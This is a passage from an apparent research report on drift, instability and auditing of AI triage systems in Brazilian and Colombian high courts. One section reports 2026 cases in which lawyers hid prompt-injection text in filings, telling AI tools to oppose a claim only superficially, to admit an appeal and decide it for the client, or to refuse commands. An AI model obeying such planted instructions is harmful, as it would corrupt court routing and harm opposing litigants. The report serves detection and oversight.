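| Mixed years | Mixed years | 78 | 78 | 72 | 76 |
| Up to 2013 | 2014–2015 | 72 | 64 | 69 | 68 |
| Up to 2013 | 2016–2017 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 66 |
| Up to 2005 | 2016–2017 | 69 | 59 | 46 | 58 |

The first three rows use equal amounts of training data, so the fall from 76% to 68% and 66% is not due to a smaller training set. The last row is weaker evidence of ageing, because stopping in 2005 left far fewer training cases (144 instead of 350 for Article 8). The Article 8 test also had 56 cases, so its 46% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

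Most of the fall in the score came as soon as the test cases were later than the training cases, and the next two years added little. Gradual change in the law would probably produce a steadier decline. Part of the fall may arise because a random split puts near-identical cases, such as several complaints about the same events, into both training and test sets, which would inflate the score on mixed years.

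Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022) found a similar gap when they sorted British and EU legislation by topic in *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*. For 18 British topics, the F1 score over all labels together fell from 89.3 with a random split to 80.4 with a time-ordered one. For about 20 EU topics, it fell from 86.8 to 79.3. When every topic counted equally, however rare, the British and EU scores each fell by about 12 points. The score for biomedical articles, sorted into 16 topics, fell by only half a point.

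Relative to a random split, the mix of topics had shifted even more in the biomedical collection, so a changing mix alone does not seem to explain the losses on legislation. Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) suggest in *ChronosLex* that changes in vocabulary also matter. They found that the words associated with a given label changed over time in the British and EU laws and in 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

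They then trained one model on the older half of each training set and another on the newer half. The newer half gave better results on all six tasks. In naming the articles that the human rights court had found violated, the average F1 score per article was 52 with newer cases and 48 with older ones. Using both halves gave 53, so a court that threw away its older cases would lose useful examples.

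Retraining also must not erase what the model has already learned. Santosh and colleagues trained a model on one period at a time, in chronological order. This improved results on three tasks but worsened them on the other three, including both that used court cases, apparently because the model adapted too closely to the latest period. Mixing some older cases into each round of training is one way to limit this. In a test that moved the cut-off date forward year by year, such methods mostly beat ordinary training, but on court cases they gained less than two points. Moving the date matters because a single cut-off may coincide with an unusual event, such as the pandemic.

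The largest recent test, Ovcharov's *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), uses 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions. Models predicted from the facts whether the court granted a claim fully, partly or not at all. A model trained on decisions from 2008 to 2013 had an average F1 score of 67.2 on later decisions from that period but 46.9 on decisions from 2022 to 2026, a loss of 20.3 points. A larger model lost 27.2 points. In the companion study on tokenizers, a much simpler classifier lost 27.9 points, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

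Wartime decisions were harder to predict even for a model trained on them, which scored 60.3. About 7 of the 20.3 points lost therefore reflect harder cases, and about 13 reflect outdated training. For the larger model, the split is about 9 and 18. Ovcharov partly blames new offences such as collaborating with the enemy, but these can hardly explain much in a collection of civil and commercial cases. Changes to procedure under martial law are a more plausible cause.

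Retraining restored most of the performance lost through outdated training. After being trained on the three periods in order, the larger model scored about 61 on wartime decisions, up from 42 when trained only on pre-war ones, and did slightly better than before on pre-war decisions. When trained in reverse order, it lost 12 points on wartime decisions. Each result comes from one or two training runs, and few courts will face a change as abrupt as an invasion, but the results suggest that a court could repair much of this kind of drift if it had correctly labelled recent cases.

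### Unstable answers and new model versions

A language model can give different answers to the same question on the same day. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge dissented. They had a model summarise the facts and both sides' arguments, then asked each of three other models 20 times per case which party should win. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero. Even so, Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once for 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4%.

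The researchers picked these cases because judges had disagreed about them, and the models are several generations old. Routine sorting with a current model should therefore be more stable. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found the analysis sound in all of them; the model had weighed the arguments differently. Borderline appeals are a concern because a litigant's track could depend on which run the court used.

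Run-to-run variation can look like drift, but it is not drift, because the chance of each answer stays the same over time. Suppose a model assigns an appeal to Theme 500 in 14 of 20 runs and to Theme 6 in the other six. Two single runs then have a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of disagreeing, although nothing has changed. A court that compares an old and a new version of the model should therefore also run the old version twice. If the two runs of the old version differ on 40 of 1,000 appeals, while the old and new versions differ on 100, the new version probably accounts for the extra 60 or so.

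*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studied version changes outside law. Successive models used the same prompts to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. With a simple prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut the share of grades that matched human ones from 56% to 36% on one collection and from 60% to 39% on another. With a more structured prompt, the same replacement raised it on both. A court therefore cannot tell from a new model's general ability whether it will work better with the court's existing instructions.

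The paper reports that, with the simple prompt, GPT-5 Mini got 28.0% of its predecessor's correct grades wrong. This is probably a share of all grades, since losing 28% of the correct ones could not have lowered the match rate by 20 points. If so, the new model got about half of the previously correct grades wrong. Smaller updates did less damage, and the figure was 2.3% for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Repeat runs of the Gemini Flash models barely changed the overall match rate, so differences of several points are unlikely to be due to chance.

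A model upgrade can also raise average accuracy while making the results worse in some cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but 5.7% of its grades were wrong where the older model's had been right. In a court, such an upgrade would help some litigants and harm others.

Requirements that the prompt doesn't state seem especially vulnerable to model updates. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tracked how well successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met various requirements, and performance fell in 22.9% of the comparisons. Large falls were almost twice as common when the prompt did not mention the requirement. In the costly-medicine example, a prompt might not specify whether the date of filing or the date of judgment counts. One version might use the date of judgment and the next the date of filing, so the court's practice would change even though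 its prompt had not.

A court may not know that its model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on how a model used as an evaluator influences another system's preferences. In May 2026 the researchers found a strong effect with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. In June they repeated the experiment with the same version name and found no effect in any of eight runs. They conclude that the provider must have updated the model without announcing it. Something clearly changed, but outsiders cannot confirm what, and this is a single case.

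*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives weaker evidence of the same problem. A Claude model wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. The paper suggests that the provider's infrastructure may have changed, but one pass and one failure could equally be run-to-run variation.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a fixed, dated version of a model where the provider offers one, and testing again after every update. A court that runs a model on its own computers has more control over the version. Neither arrangement protects the court against changes in the cases or the law, which can matter more the longer it keeps the same model.

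### Drift or an unrecorded change of policy

Suppose a court's software flags 600 appeals a month as possibly raising new questions, and a year later it flags 400. Drift could explain the drop if lawyers have changed how they write appeals and the model now gives lower scores to those that raise new questions. Or an official may have raised the threshold for flagging from 10% to 30% during a busy month because staff could not read all the flagged files. The monthly totals would be the same in both cases.

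The official's decision changes policy. By the formula in the section on specification, a missed question now counts as 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, down from nine times. The justices might well have agreed to this if asked. But if the official just changed a setting, there may be no recorded decision that anyone could read, challenge or reverse.

Editing a prompt can settle an open legal question, though the person making the edit might think of it as a technical correction. An example is telling the model to use the date of filing when a medicine is registered during a case.

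A litigant on the wrong track is affected the same way whether the cause was drift or an official's choice, but the court needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. If the model's training is out of date, staff need to label recent cases and retrain it. If someone moved the threshold, the court can restore it in minutes, but it first has to decide whether that person had the authority to change it and whether the new balance was right.

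Some changes are hard to classify. Somebody wrote the rule that makes VICTOR stop suggesting rare themes, but the flow of appeals determines which themes it drops and when, so nobody at the STF has to decide to drop a particular theme. When a provider silently updates a model, somebody has decided to change it, but that person works outside the court and probably did not have its cases in mind.

### Missing measurements from courts

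Nearly all the evidence on drift comes from researchers' models and stored files. No court appears to have published a measurement of drift in live triage. The STF's one accuracy figure for VICTOR, from June 2025, cannot show a trend, because the court would have to measure the same thing in the same way at least twice.

The laboratory results could overstate the problem for a court that retrains its model often and has attentive analysts. They could also understate it, because most of the models predicted outcomes or broad topics from clean published texts, while a court that sorts appeals works from scans and has to keep up with a list of themes that changes during the year.

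*JURI SAYS* (2020), by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, presents the closest thing to a live test, a website that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights from documents the court publishes early in a case, often years before judgment. The site showed each prediction next to the eventual decision. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, the system learned from new decisions every month and then predicted those of the following month. These were real forecasts, but they concerned judgments rather than how a registry should sort cases. And because the model kept learning, its record could not show how quickly a system deteriorates when a court does not retrain it.

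## How litigants respond to an automated filter

The filter itself causes some of the changes in the cases that reach a court. A lawyer whose appeal gets through will use the same wording again, and colleagues will copy it. When the court retrains its model on recent files, those files contain the copied wording.

Much of the way litigants respond to a filter is legitimate. Every special appeal to the STJ now needs a section arguing that its question is relevant, and lawyers will naturally look for paragraphs that have worked before. The appellant's lawyer also writes the summary that must accompany each appeal, and the court may use that summary to group appeals, which gives lawyers more influence over the grouping. A lawyer who wants to avoid a theme with an unfavourable answer can describe the dispute in words that the theme does not use. A method that compares words would then rank the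 theme lower, even though the legal question is the same.

The presumption of relevance for claims above 500 minimum wages (R$810,500 in 2026) creates a similar incentive. A party with a claim worth R$790,000 gains a lot by finding another R$21,000 of losses to include.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this effect in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is meant to predict, so the distribution P(x, y) from the section on drift depends on which model the court uses. Suppose a model flags an appeal as raising a new question if the appeal mentions consequences for the whole country. In the first year 100 appeals do so, and 80 of them raise a new question, so precision is 80%. Lawyers notice, and the next year 400 appeals mention national consequences but only 95 raise a new question, so precision falls to 24%. The court retrains the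 model, which now relies on some other sign, and lawyers adapt again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data change only slightly in response to each new model. The stable model is the best one for the filings it brings about, but a different model might have performed better by bringing about filings that were easier to sort.

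Retraining can also make matters worse, depending on the labels. If lawyers label the 400 appeals without seeing the flags, the new model learns that mentioning national consequences is weak evidence that an appeal meets the legal test. But if the court uses its analysts' past decisions as labels, and the analysts accepted 300 of the 400 flags, the new model learns that appeals with the phrase meet the test three times out of four. It then keeps flagging those appeals, and more lawyers start using the phrase.

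Researchers do not appear to have measured how litigants adapt to a court's triage software. The nearest evidence from the STF concerns a purely legal filter.

### Binding precedents and repeat cases

The STF may adopt a binding precedent only on a question that courts or public bodies answer differently, that causes serious legal uncertainty and that keeps producing similar cases. Tinarrage and colleagues studied five of the 58 binding precedents the court then had and found that citations of them kept growing. In 2018, citations of Precedent 11 and Precedent 37 were still increasing, about ten and four years after the STF published them. In the US Supreme Court, by contrast, citations of an important decision usually peak and then decline exponentially.

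The researchers also mention earlier studies in which some binding precedents seemed to create new demand. The citation counts are consistent with that idea but do not prove it. The STF picks questions on which cases are already multiplying, so the counts might have grown anyway. Judges can also cite a precedent to reject a weak appeal in one line, so more citations may partly reflect quicker rejections. And four years may be too short for citations of Precedent 37 to have peaked.

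Tinarrage and colleagues proposed five hypotheses for the continued growth. They found that different combinations apply to each precedent and concluded that no single cause explains the growth for all five precedents.

The content of the precedents suggests some ways that answering a legal question can produce more cases. Precedent 11 allows handcuffs only where there is some risk, and unjustified use can void the proceedings. Every defendant who appeared in handcuffs therefore gained an argument whose success depends on the facts of the case. Precedent 26 lets people convicted of crimes such as murder or drug dealing move to a less strict prison regime, but judges may order a criminological examination first, and lawyers can then dispute whether it was necessary. The constitution also lets anyone affected by a decision that contradicts a binding precedent complain directly to the STF, which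 gives lawyers a reason to frame a dispute as a breach of a binding precedent.

Lawyers could read these precedents but cannot see the criteria inside a trained model, so they would probably adapt to software more slowly, mainly by observing which filings pass.

### Hidden instructions in Brazilian filings

In 2026 Brazilian courts discovered that some lawyers had tried a cruder method: hiding text in their filings that people could not see but software could read, with instructions for any AI that processed the document. This method, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text, and may treat part of the document as a command. CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026), which Brazil's National Council of Justice approved unanimously on 9 June, warns that such text could silently manipulate triage, classification and the order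 of cases, as well as summaries and drafts.

A conventional classifier cannot obey a command, but hidden words can still change its scores if the text extraction picks them up.

On 12 May, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers R$84,200, about a tenth of the value of their client's claim. They had used hidden text to tell an AI to oppose the claim only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. An article published by OAB-MT, the bar association of Mato Grosso, calls the ruling the first public precedent of its kind. Opposing a claim is the defendant's job, so the text seems to have been aimed at the defendant's software rather than the court's, but the defendant filed no defence. The lawyers said they had wanted to protect their client from AI.

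A week later, a São Paulo judge asked a lawyer to explain a hidden passage in a petition against a bank, according to *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026). The passage contained requests for free legal aid, an urgent order and a summons for the defendant. The lawyer had filed the petition in 2025, so the passage went unnoticed for at least four months.

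Two cases in Minas Gerais also involved banks. *Prompt injection no TJMG* (Ferraz, 2026) describes a hidden passage in a Belo Horizonte case that contained the same three requests as the one in São Paulo. Lawyers may have been passing the text around, though these requests are standard at the start of a lawsuit. The judge fined the lawyer and referred the matter to the bar association. In Ibirité, on 29 May, another judge imposed an R$8,100 fine over an appeal with hidden text on all 20 pages. The text requested summaries that favoured the claimant and said the lower court had made mistakes. The lawyer called this a technical error and withdrew the appeal, but the judge found it deliberate.

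The STJ had opened an internal investigation on 20 May, and by early June it had identified at least 11 cases from four states.

The STF's first case became public on 25 September. It concerned a public servant whose appointment under a racial quota had been annulled by a Minas Gerais court. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that the lawyer hid the same passage twice in one filing, arguing that the court should admit the constitutional appeal and decide it in the client's favour. *Cristiano Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (Tribuna Hoje, 2026) describes the aim as forcing the system to accept the appeal. Of the attempts with publicly described aims at the two high courts, this one comes closest to an attack on triage, because a filter decides admission.

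The lawyer took responsibility, said the client had not known, and blamed distress that the lower courts had failed to examine the argument. On the day online voting opened, Justices Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine of R$3,242, twice the monthly minimum wage. Zanin also said he does not use AI in his analyses.

On 30 September Moraes fined a different lawyer R$5,000 over hidden text in a filing, as Pontes (2026) reported the next day in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*. The filing was for a defendant in the prosecutions over the attacks on Brazil's government buildings on 8 January 2023. The hidden text was an instruction to the software to refuse commands, which would have disrupted an AI tool more than it would have made the output favour the defendant. The lawyer denied inserting the text and said that a colleague had supplied the finished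 document. He had appealed against the fine by early November, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026).

The published accounts identify an AI tool that processed the filing in only one of these cases.

| Filing | How the text came to light | AI tool that would have read it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour claim, Pará | The court's tool Galileu raised an alert | Galileu, which blocked the text | CNJ |
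| Petition against a bank, São Paulo | Supervised use of AI tools at the court | Not named | Tavares |
| Filing against a bank, Belo Horizonte | The judge found it; method not given | Not named | Ferraz |
| Appeal against a bank, Ibirité | The bank's law firm told the court | Not named | Tavares |
| Cases at the STJ | The court found them in its own files | Not named | CNJ |
| Quota appeal, STF | The court's technology office alerted Zanin | Not named; Zanin says he does not use AI in his analyses | Macia |
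| 8 January case, STF | The court's technical staff found it | Not named | Pontes |

Zanin's statement covers the justice's own work and leaves open whether other software, such as VICTOR or MARIA, had processed the appeal before it reached Zanin's office. According to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026), the STF's IT department had built a tool to detect malicious interference, and it caught the attempt to use hidden text.

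These cases show that people have tried using hidden text and that it has been detected. None of the accounts describes an appeal that took the wrong track because of it, and in Pará the software stopped the text before it could have any effect.

The counts are also a poor guide to how common the practice is. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that the STJ had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by 11 November. The earlier figure of 11 was for cases, and one case can contain several filings. RedeTV! cites a television programme's count of 83 cases across all courts. The counts rise when courts search harder, even if lawyers try no more often. Nobody outside the STJ can tell whether its searches catch closer to 80% of such filings, in which case 40 detections mean about 50 attempts, or closer to 10%, which would mean about 400.

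The STJ justice Luis Felipe Salomão told Bonin that all the systems the court uses day to day have barriers against this kind of fraud. Such barriers can look for invisible text, but they cannot stop visible text from influencing the AI. The hidden passages in the quota appeal ran to more than 400 words, mostly legal argument. They would have been normal advocacy in ordinary black type, and might have influenced an AI summary just as much.

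### Repeat litigants and people who file once

Visible wording is therefore the more lasting problem, and it favours those who file often. A law firm with 300 similar appeals can use one wording in half of them and another in the rest. Suppose 30 appeals pass with the first wording and 15 with the second. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 2% of the time, so the firm has good reason to prefer the first. Someone who files once has only one result and cannot tell whether the wording affected it.

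Some Brazilian lawyers handle far more cases than that. A 2022 note from the courts of Mato Grosso do Sul, cited in a document from TJSP, São Paulo's state court, counted 64,037 lawsuits over payroll loans between January 2015 and August 2021. One lawyer had brought 27,924 of them, or about 350 a month. The lawyer's petitions used a stock claim that the client could not remember taking out the loan. These were ordinary lawsuits, not high court appeals, and the lawyer was not necessarily testing any software. But at that volume, even a small effect of wording would soon be noticeable.

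Public bodies have the same advantage. The social security agency, for example, is the opposing party in the pension cases under Theme 1102 and can compare results across the country.

A person who files once can benefit from a lawyer's experience, as each of those borrowers perhaps did. The disadvantage is greatest for people without a specialised lawyer. In Colombia anyone can bring a tutela without a lawyer, but the claimant's wording has less effect there because PretorIA labels the judge's ruling rather than the petition.

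Publishing a filter's criteria would narrow the gap between repeat litigants, who can work out some of the criteria anyway, and people who file once. It would also help everyone tailor their filings. This does little harm if the criteria closely follow the legal test, because an appeal written to satisfy them will usually deserve to pass. But if the model relies on a phrase that merely tends to appear in good appeals, publication makes the phrase useless as a signal, since anyone can add it. Secrecy keeps the phrase useful for a while, but mostly by preventing people who file once from learning it.

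Countermeasures can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Once a model is trained to give lower scores to filings that contain a copied phrase, a first-time litigant who uses the phrase truthfully gets a lower score too. In Ibirité the bank's law firm found the hidden instructions in a claimant's appeal, but a claimant without such a firm would be less likely to find them in a bank's filing. Clients may not know what their own lawyers have filed, and the lawyer in the quota case said this was true of the public servant.

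## Why a change in routing can go unseen, and how checking outcomes would reveal it

A high court could start returning the wrong appeals without noticing. This depends less on how good the software is than on who looks at which cases afterwards. The argument has four premises:

1. Judges fully examine mainly the cases that triage lets through.
2. Staff who confirm the software's suggestions see one file at a time and may defer to it.
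3. Courts score the software against labels that it helped to produce.
4. Litigants cannot compare the routing of their own case with that of others.

If all four are true, the number of wrongly filtered cases can grow without anyone who could act on it finding out. The evidence on deference is the most mixed.

### Judges mostly see what triage let through

In 2019 Colombia's Constitutional Court received 620,242 tutela files and issued 404 decisions in cases it had selected, according to Saavedra and Upegui. That is about one decision for every 1,500 files, although some decisions covered several files. If the court's selection had got worse that year, the 404 decisions would not have revealed it, because the neglected cases would have been among the other files.

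Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a company that made very small loans. When the loan officer approved a loan that the AI system would have rejected, D'Amour could check the system's prediction against whether the borrower repaid. This check was impossible when the officer rejected a loan that the system would have approved, because there was no repayment to observe.

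Judges see the weak appeals that the software wrongly kept but not the sound ones it wrongly returned. Complaints inside the court will therefore mostly be about weak appeals, and a technical team that responds to them will tend to make the filter stricter.

The same gap makes it hard to compare two versions of the software. Suppose the current version returned 50,000 appeals last year, and a new version would have kept 2,000 of them. Those 2,000 might be deserving appeals or weak ones, and the court cannot tell which from its records. D'Amour explains that the cases the live system refused and the alternative would accept determine how uncertain the comparison is.

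Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, called verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already seem ill, they cannot properly judge the quick test that came before it. One remedy is to give the definitive test to some of the other patients too. A court can do the equivalent by having a lawyer read some of the appeals it has returned. This is easier for courts than for lenders, who cannot find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

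### How far staff defer to the machine

An analyst who checks suggestions one by one learns little about trends. Suppose an analyst approves 100 returns a week and 1.5% of them are wrong. If that rate doubles, the number of wrong returns rises from three every two weeks to three a week. The analyst will not notice the increase, because they already missed these mistakes when checking.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people also rely on the suggestion itself. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations on subjects such as vaccines and housing. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. In the main collection, workers spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though an extra question about how helpful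 the suggestions were may explain part of the difference. Workers with suggestions felt more confident, and they adopted so many of them that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. They were apparently still paying attention, since they did not fail simple comprehension checks significantly more often. Like matching an appeal to a theme, the task involved choosing from a fixed list, but these workers were not lawyers.

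Judges seem harder to influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, finds no sign of over-reliance in the available studies, most of which concern American risk scores for defendants. In the first randomised field trial of such scores, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, though some of that agreement would have happened anyway. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the recommendations in their own trial did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. The review also cites a study in which the influence of such recommendations shrank over time.

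The evidence closest to registry work comes from Los Angeles. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students review requests for default judgment, which a court can grant when the person sued does not respond. Some students had an AI assistant that assessed each legal requirement and quoted the relevant passages from the file. Those students were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than the others.

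The students sometimes disagreed with the assistant. An earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), gives separate results for each requirement. On the date of the last payment, unaided students were right 78% of the time, the assistant alone 86%, and students with the assistant 88%, so they probably corrected some of its mistakes. On whether the request matched the original complaint, the assistant was right 93% of the time, but students using it were right 90% of the time, no better than unaided students. The session lasted only four hours, though, and the researchers warn that over-reliance could develop over weeks or months of use. Students also had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys average about four.

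Analysts who match appeals to themes do repetitive work with little time, so they may plausibly defer to the software to some extent, but no published study seems to have measured this in a high court. More mistakes can get through even if analysts defer little. If they consistently catch 80% of the software's mistakes and it starts making twice as many, the number they miss will also double.

### Scoring the software against its own suggestions

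Every time an analyst confirms the software's suggestion, the court gains a label it can later use to score the software. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the language model scored significantly higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions than against labels from people who had not.

Such scores can stay the same while the software gets worse. Suppose it makes 1,000 suggestions, 850 of them right, and analysts reject 100 of the 150 wrong ones. The court counts the other 900 as correct and records 90% accuracy. A year later, only 750 of 1,000 suggestions are right, but the analysts trust the software more and reject only 100 of the 250 wrong ones. The court still records 90%, although true accuracy has fallen from 85% to 75%.

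A decline of this kind might not show in the STF's figure of around 90% for VICTOR, though there is no evidence that one has occurred. Worledge and colleagues avoided the problem by having law students label the cases afresh instead of using the court's past decisions.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, finds a related weakness in the New York courts' rules on AI. Lawyers must review AI-assisted filings carefully and independently, but judges have to improvise their own tests, so in Williams's view the system substitutes process for evidence. The same criticism applies to a court that answers questions about accuracy by saying that a person confirms every label.

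### What litigants can see

A Brazilian litigant normally learns which theme a court has applied and can tell if it is the wrong one, but does not learn whether other people with the same argument got a hearing. Colombian litigants learn even less. The court publishes a list of the rulings it has selected, but the selection chamber's meetings are confidential and nobody can appeal its decisions.

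India's published cause lists make comparison easier because they show when the court hears each matter. In *Beyond Efficiency*, Yogesh D. (2026) warns that software trained on past listings could reproduce disparities in how soon courts heard different kinds of case. Researchers could look for such disparities in the cause lists, but the lists omit petitions held up by alleged defects.

### Which changes existing safeguards would catch

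Courts already have ways to correct individual mistakes, and some of these methods would also reveal a change in routing. The table covers three possible changes: a faulty update that sends all cases on a common subject to the wrong track, a slow rise in mistakes across many subjects, and a new legal question that the software files under an old category.

| Safeguard | Faulty update | Slow rise | New question under an old category |
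|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeals (Brazil) | Likely to catch it within months | Unlikely | Possible, if a litigant explains the difference well |
| Requests to reconsider (Colombia) | Possible, if an official notices | Unlikely | Possible for a well-known case |
| Complaints by lawyers | Likely, if it affects large firms or public bodies | Unlikely | Possible in a specialised field |
| Backlog statistics | Only if total volumes change sharply | No | No |

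In Brazil, when a lower court rejects an appeal because of a theme, the litigant can file an internal appeal, which a panel of the same court decides. Someone whose case is on hold can ask for its release by showing that it raises a different question. Both remedies depend on a lawyer noticing that the case doesn't match the theme. Under the civil procedure code, a panel that unanimously finds an internal appeal plainly unfounded fines the litigant 1% to 5% of the value of the case, which discourages weak attempts.

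Even successful objections may not reveal a pattern. Suppose the high court wrongly returns 750 appeals a year, one litigant in ten objects, and half of those who object succeed. That makes about 38 corrections a year, or roughly one for each of the 33 state and federal regional courts. If the number of wrong returns doubled, each court would see about two. The high court could notice the increase only if it collected these corrections and counted them by theme.

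In Colombia, once the selection chamber has left a ruling out, only the court's justices, the attorney general, the ombudsman and the state's legal defence agency can ask it to reconsider, and they must do so within 15 calendar days. About 26,000 new files arrive in that time. These officials can request review of a case that someone brings to their attention, but they can hardly check whether PretorIA has begun to miss a category of cases. Public bodies also have an advantage because the legal defence agency can put cases forward for them, as it did for Colpensiones, the state pension administrator, in a case listed in a selection order from August 2020.

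The staff unit that proposes cases to the Colombian court is another safeguard, because its duties include detecting problems in the selection procedure and reporting them to the full chamber. The unit could run many of the checks below without changing its role.

Lawyers' complaints are best at revealing sudden changes that affect many similar cases. A firm with 300 appeals on the same question will notice if they all come back under the wrong theme. It is much less likely to notice if the share with the wrong theme rises from 1.5% to 3%, or from about five appeals to nine.

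Backlog statistics can make a fault look like progress, because a court that wrongly returns more appeals has fewer pending. In lower courts, appeal rates are a better measure of quality. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI assistant with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. At the median level of exposure to judges who had both the assistant and targeted training, districts resolved 6.3% more cases, while appeals fell slightly. This is useful evidence that the extra speed did not harm quality. But a litigant whose appeal a supreme court has returned usually has no higher court to turn to, so a low appeal rate there would be little evidence that appeals were being returned correctly.

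### Reading a random sample of returned appeals

Lawyers in large lawsuits face a similar problem when they use software to search millions of documents for relevant ones. They estimate how many relevant documents the software missed with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents it discarded.

A court could do the same with filtered-out cases. It would draw returned appeals at random, remove the software's label and the analyst's decision, and give the files to experienced lawyers who had not handled them. The court should mix in some appeals it kept, so that the lawyers cannot guess how it routed each file. The lawyers would choose a track for each appeal, and the court would compare their choices with the tracks the appeals actually took.

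*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labelling, similarly showed readers the model's label only after they had recorded their own. Several times, the model had correctly found examples that people had missed. A court could therefore show its readers the software's label at the end and record separately whether they change their minds.

Suppose a court receives 60,000 appeals in a year and returns 50,000. Readers examine 400 of the returned appeals and find that the court should have kept six of them, or 1.5%. At that rate, the court wrongly returned about 750 of the 50,000. This estimate is rough because the sample contains only six errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 275 to 1,620.

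Suppose the error rate among returned appeals doubles the next year because the software files appeals that raise a new question under an old theme. Suppose also, as in the table, that 6,000 of the 10,000 appeals the court kept belonged there in both years.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals wrongly returned | 750 | 1,500 |
| Share of returned appeals that are wrong | 1.5% | 3% |
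| Overall accuracy | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Recall for appeals the court should keep | 89% | 80% |

Another 750 litigants wrongly lose their chance of a hearing, but overall accuracy falls by only 1.25 percentage points, which a court could easily dismiss as ordinary variation.

A yearly sample of 400 would probably not reveal the doubling either. It would have only about a 30% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. The usual target is 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of files needed in each period is then

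n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old error rate (1.5%), p₂ the new one (3%) and p̄ their average (2.25%). The result is about 1,530 files in each year. A larger change takes far fewer files to detect, about 120 in each period if the error rate jumped to 10%.

Before VICTOR, the STF estimated that each file took half an hour. At that rate, 1,530 files would take 765 hours, a little under half of one analyst's working year. Spread over a year, this is about 30 files a week. Reading all 60,000 appeals would take 30,000 hours.

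Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how likely a doubling is and how bad the court considers a wrong return. In the earlier threshold example, one wrong return was as bad as losing four and a half hours of staff time. At that rate, avoiding 750 of them would be worth 3,375 hours, and the check would be worthwhile if the chance of a doubling in a given year were above about 23%. If the court considered a wrong return as bad as losing a 40-hour working week, a chance of less than 3% would be enough. These figures assume that a doubling would otherwise last one more year, and they leave out the value of reopening the 20 or so wrongly returned appeals that readers would find even in a normal year.

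A random sample contains few cases from small groups. If prisoners file 1% of the returned appeals, a sample of 1,530 will include about 15 of theirs. A court concerned about such a group should sample more of its cases and correct for the extra cases when it calculates the overall rate.

Readers in Colombia would need a different question, because the court doesn't have to select any particular ruling. They could judge whether a particular PretorIA label fits a ruling, or whether they would have proposed the ruling to the chamber.

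Worledge and colleagues have done much the same in a real court. Before testing their assistant, they audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. Mistakes in these cases rarely come to light, because only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond. The audit found that 4% of the cases had defects serious enough to bar judgment, such as a debt that was too old. Another 10% needed a smaller award, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 8%. But the court handles up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, and at a 4% rate, up to 1,200 of them would have such defects. The mistakes came from human review, so courts that don't use AI could benefit from this kind of audit too.

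### When reviewers disagree about the right label

One objection is that legal tests are disputed, so the readers' labels may be no better than the software's. If readers disagree about 5% of files, an error rate of 1.5% might only reflect which reader got which file.

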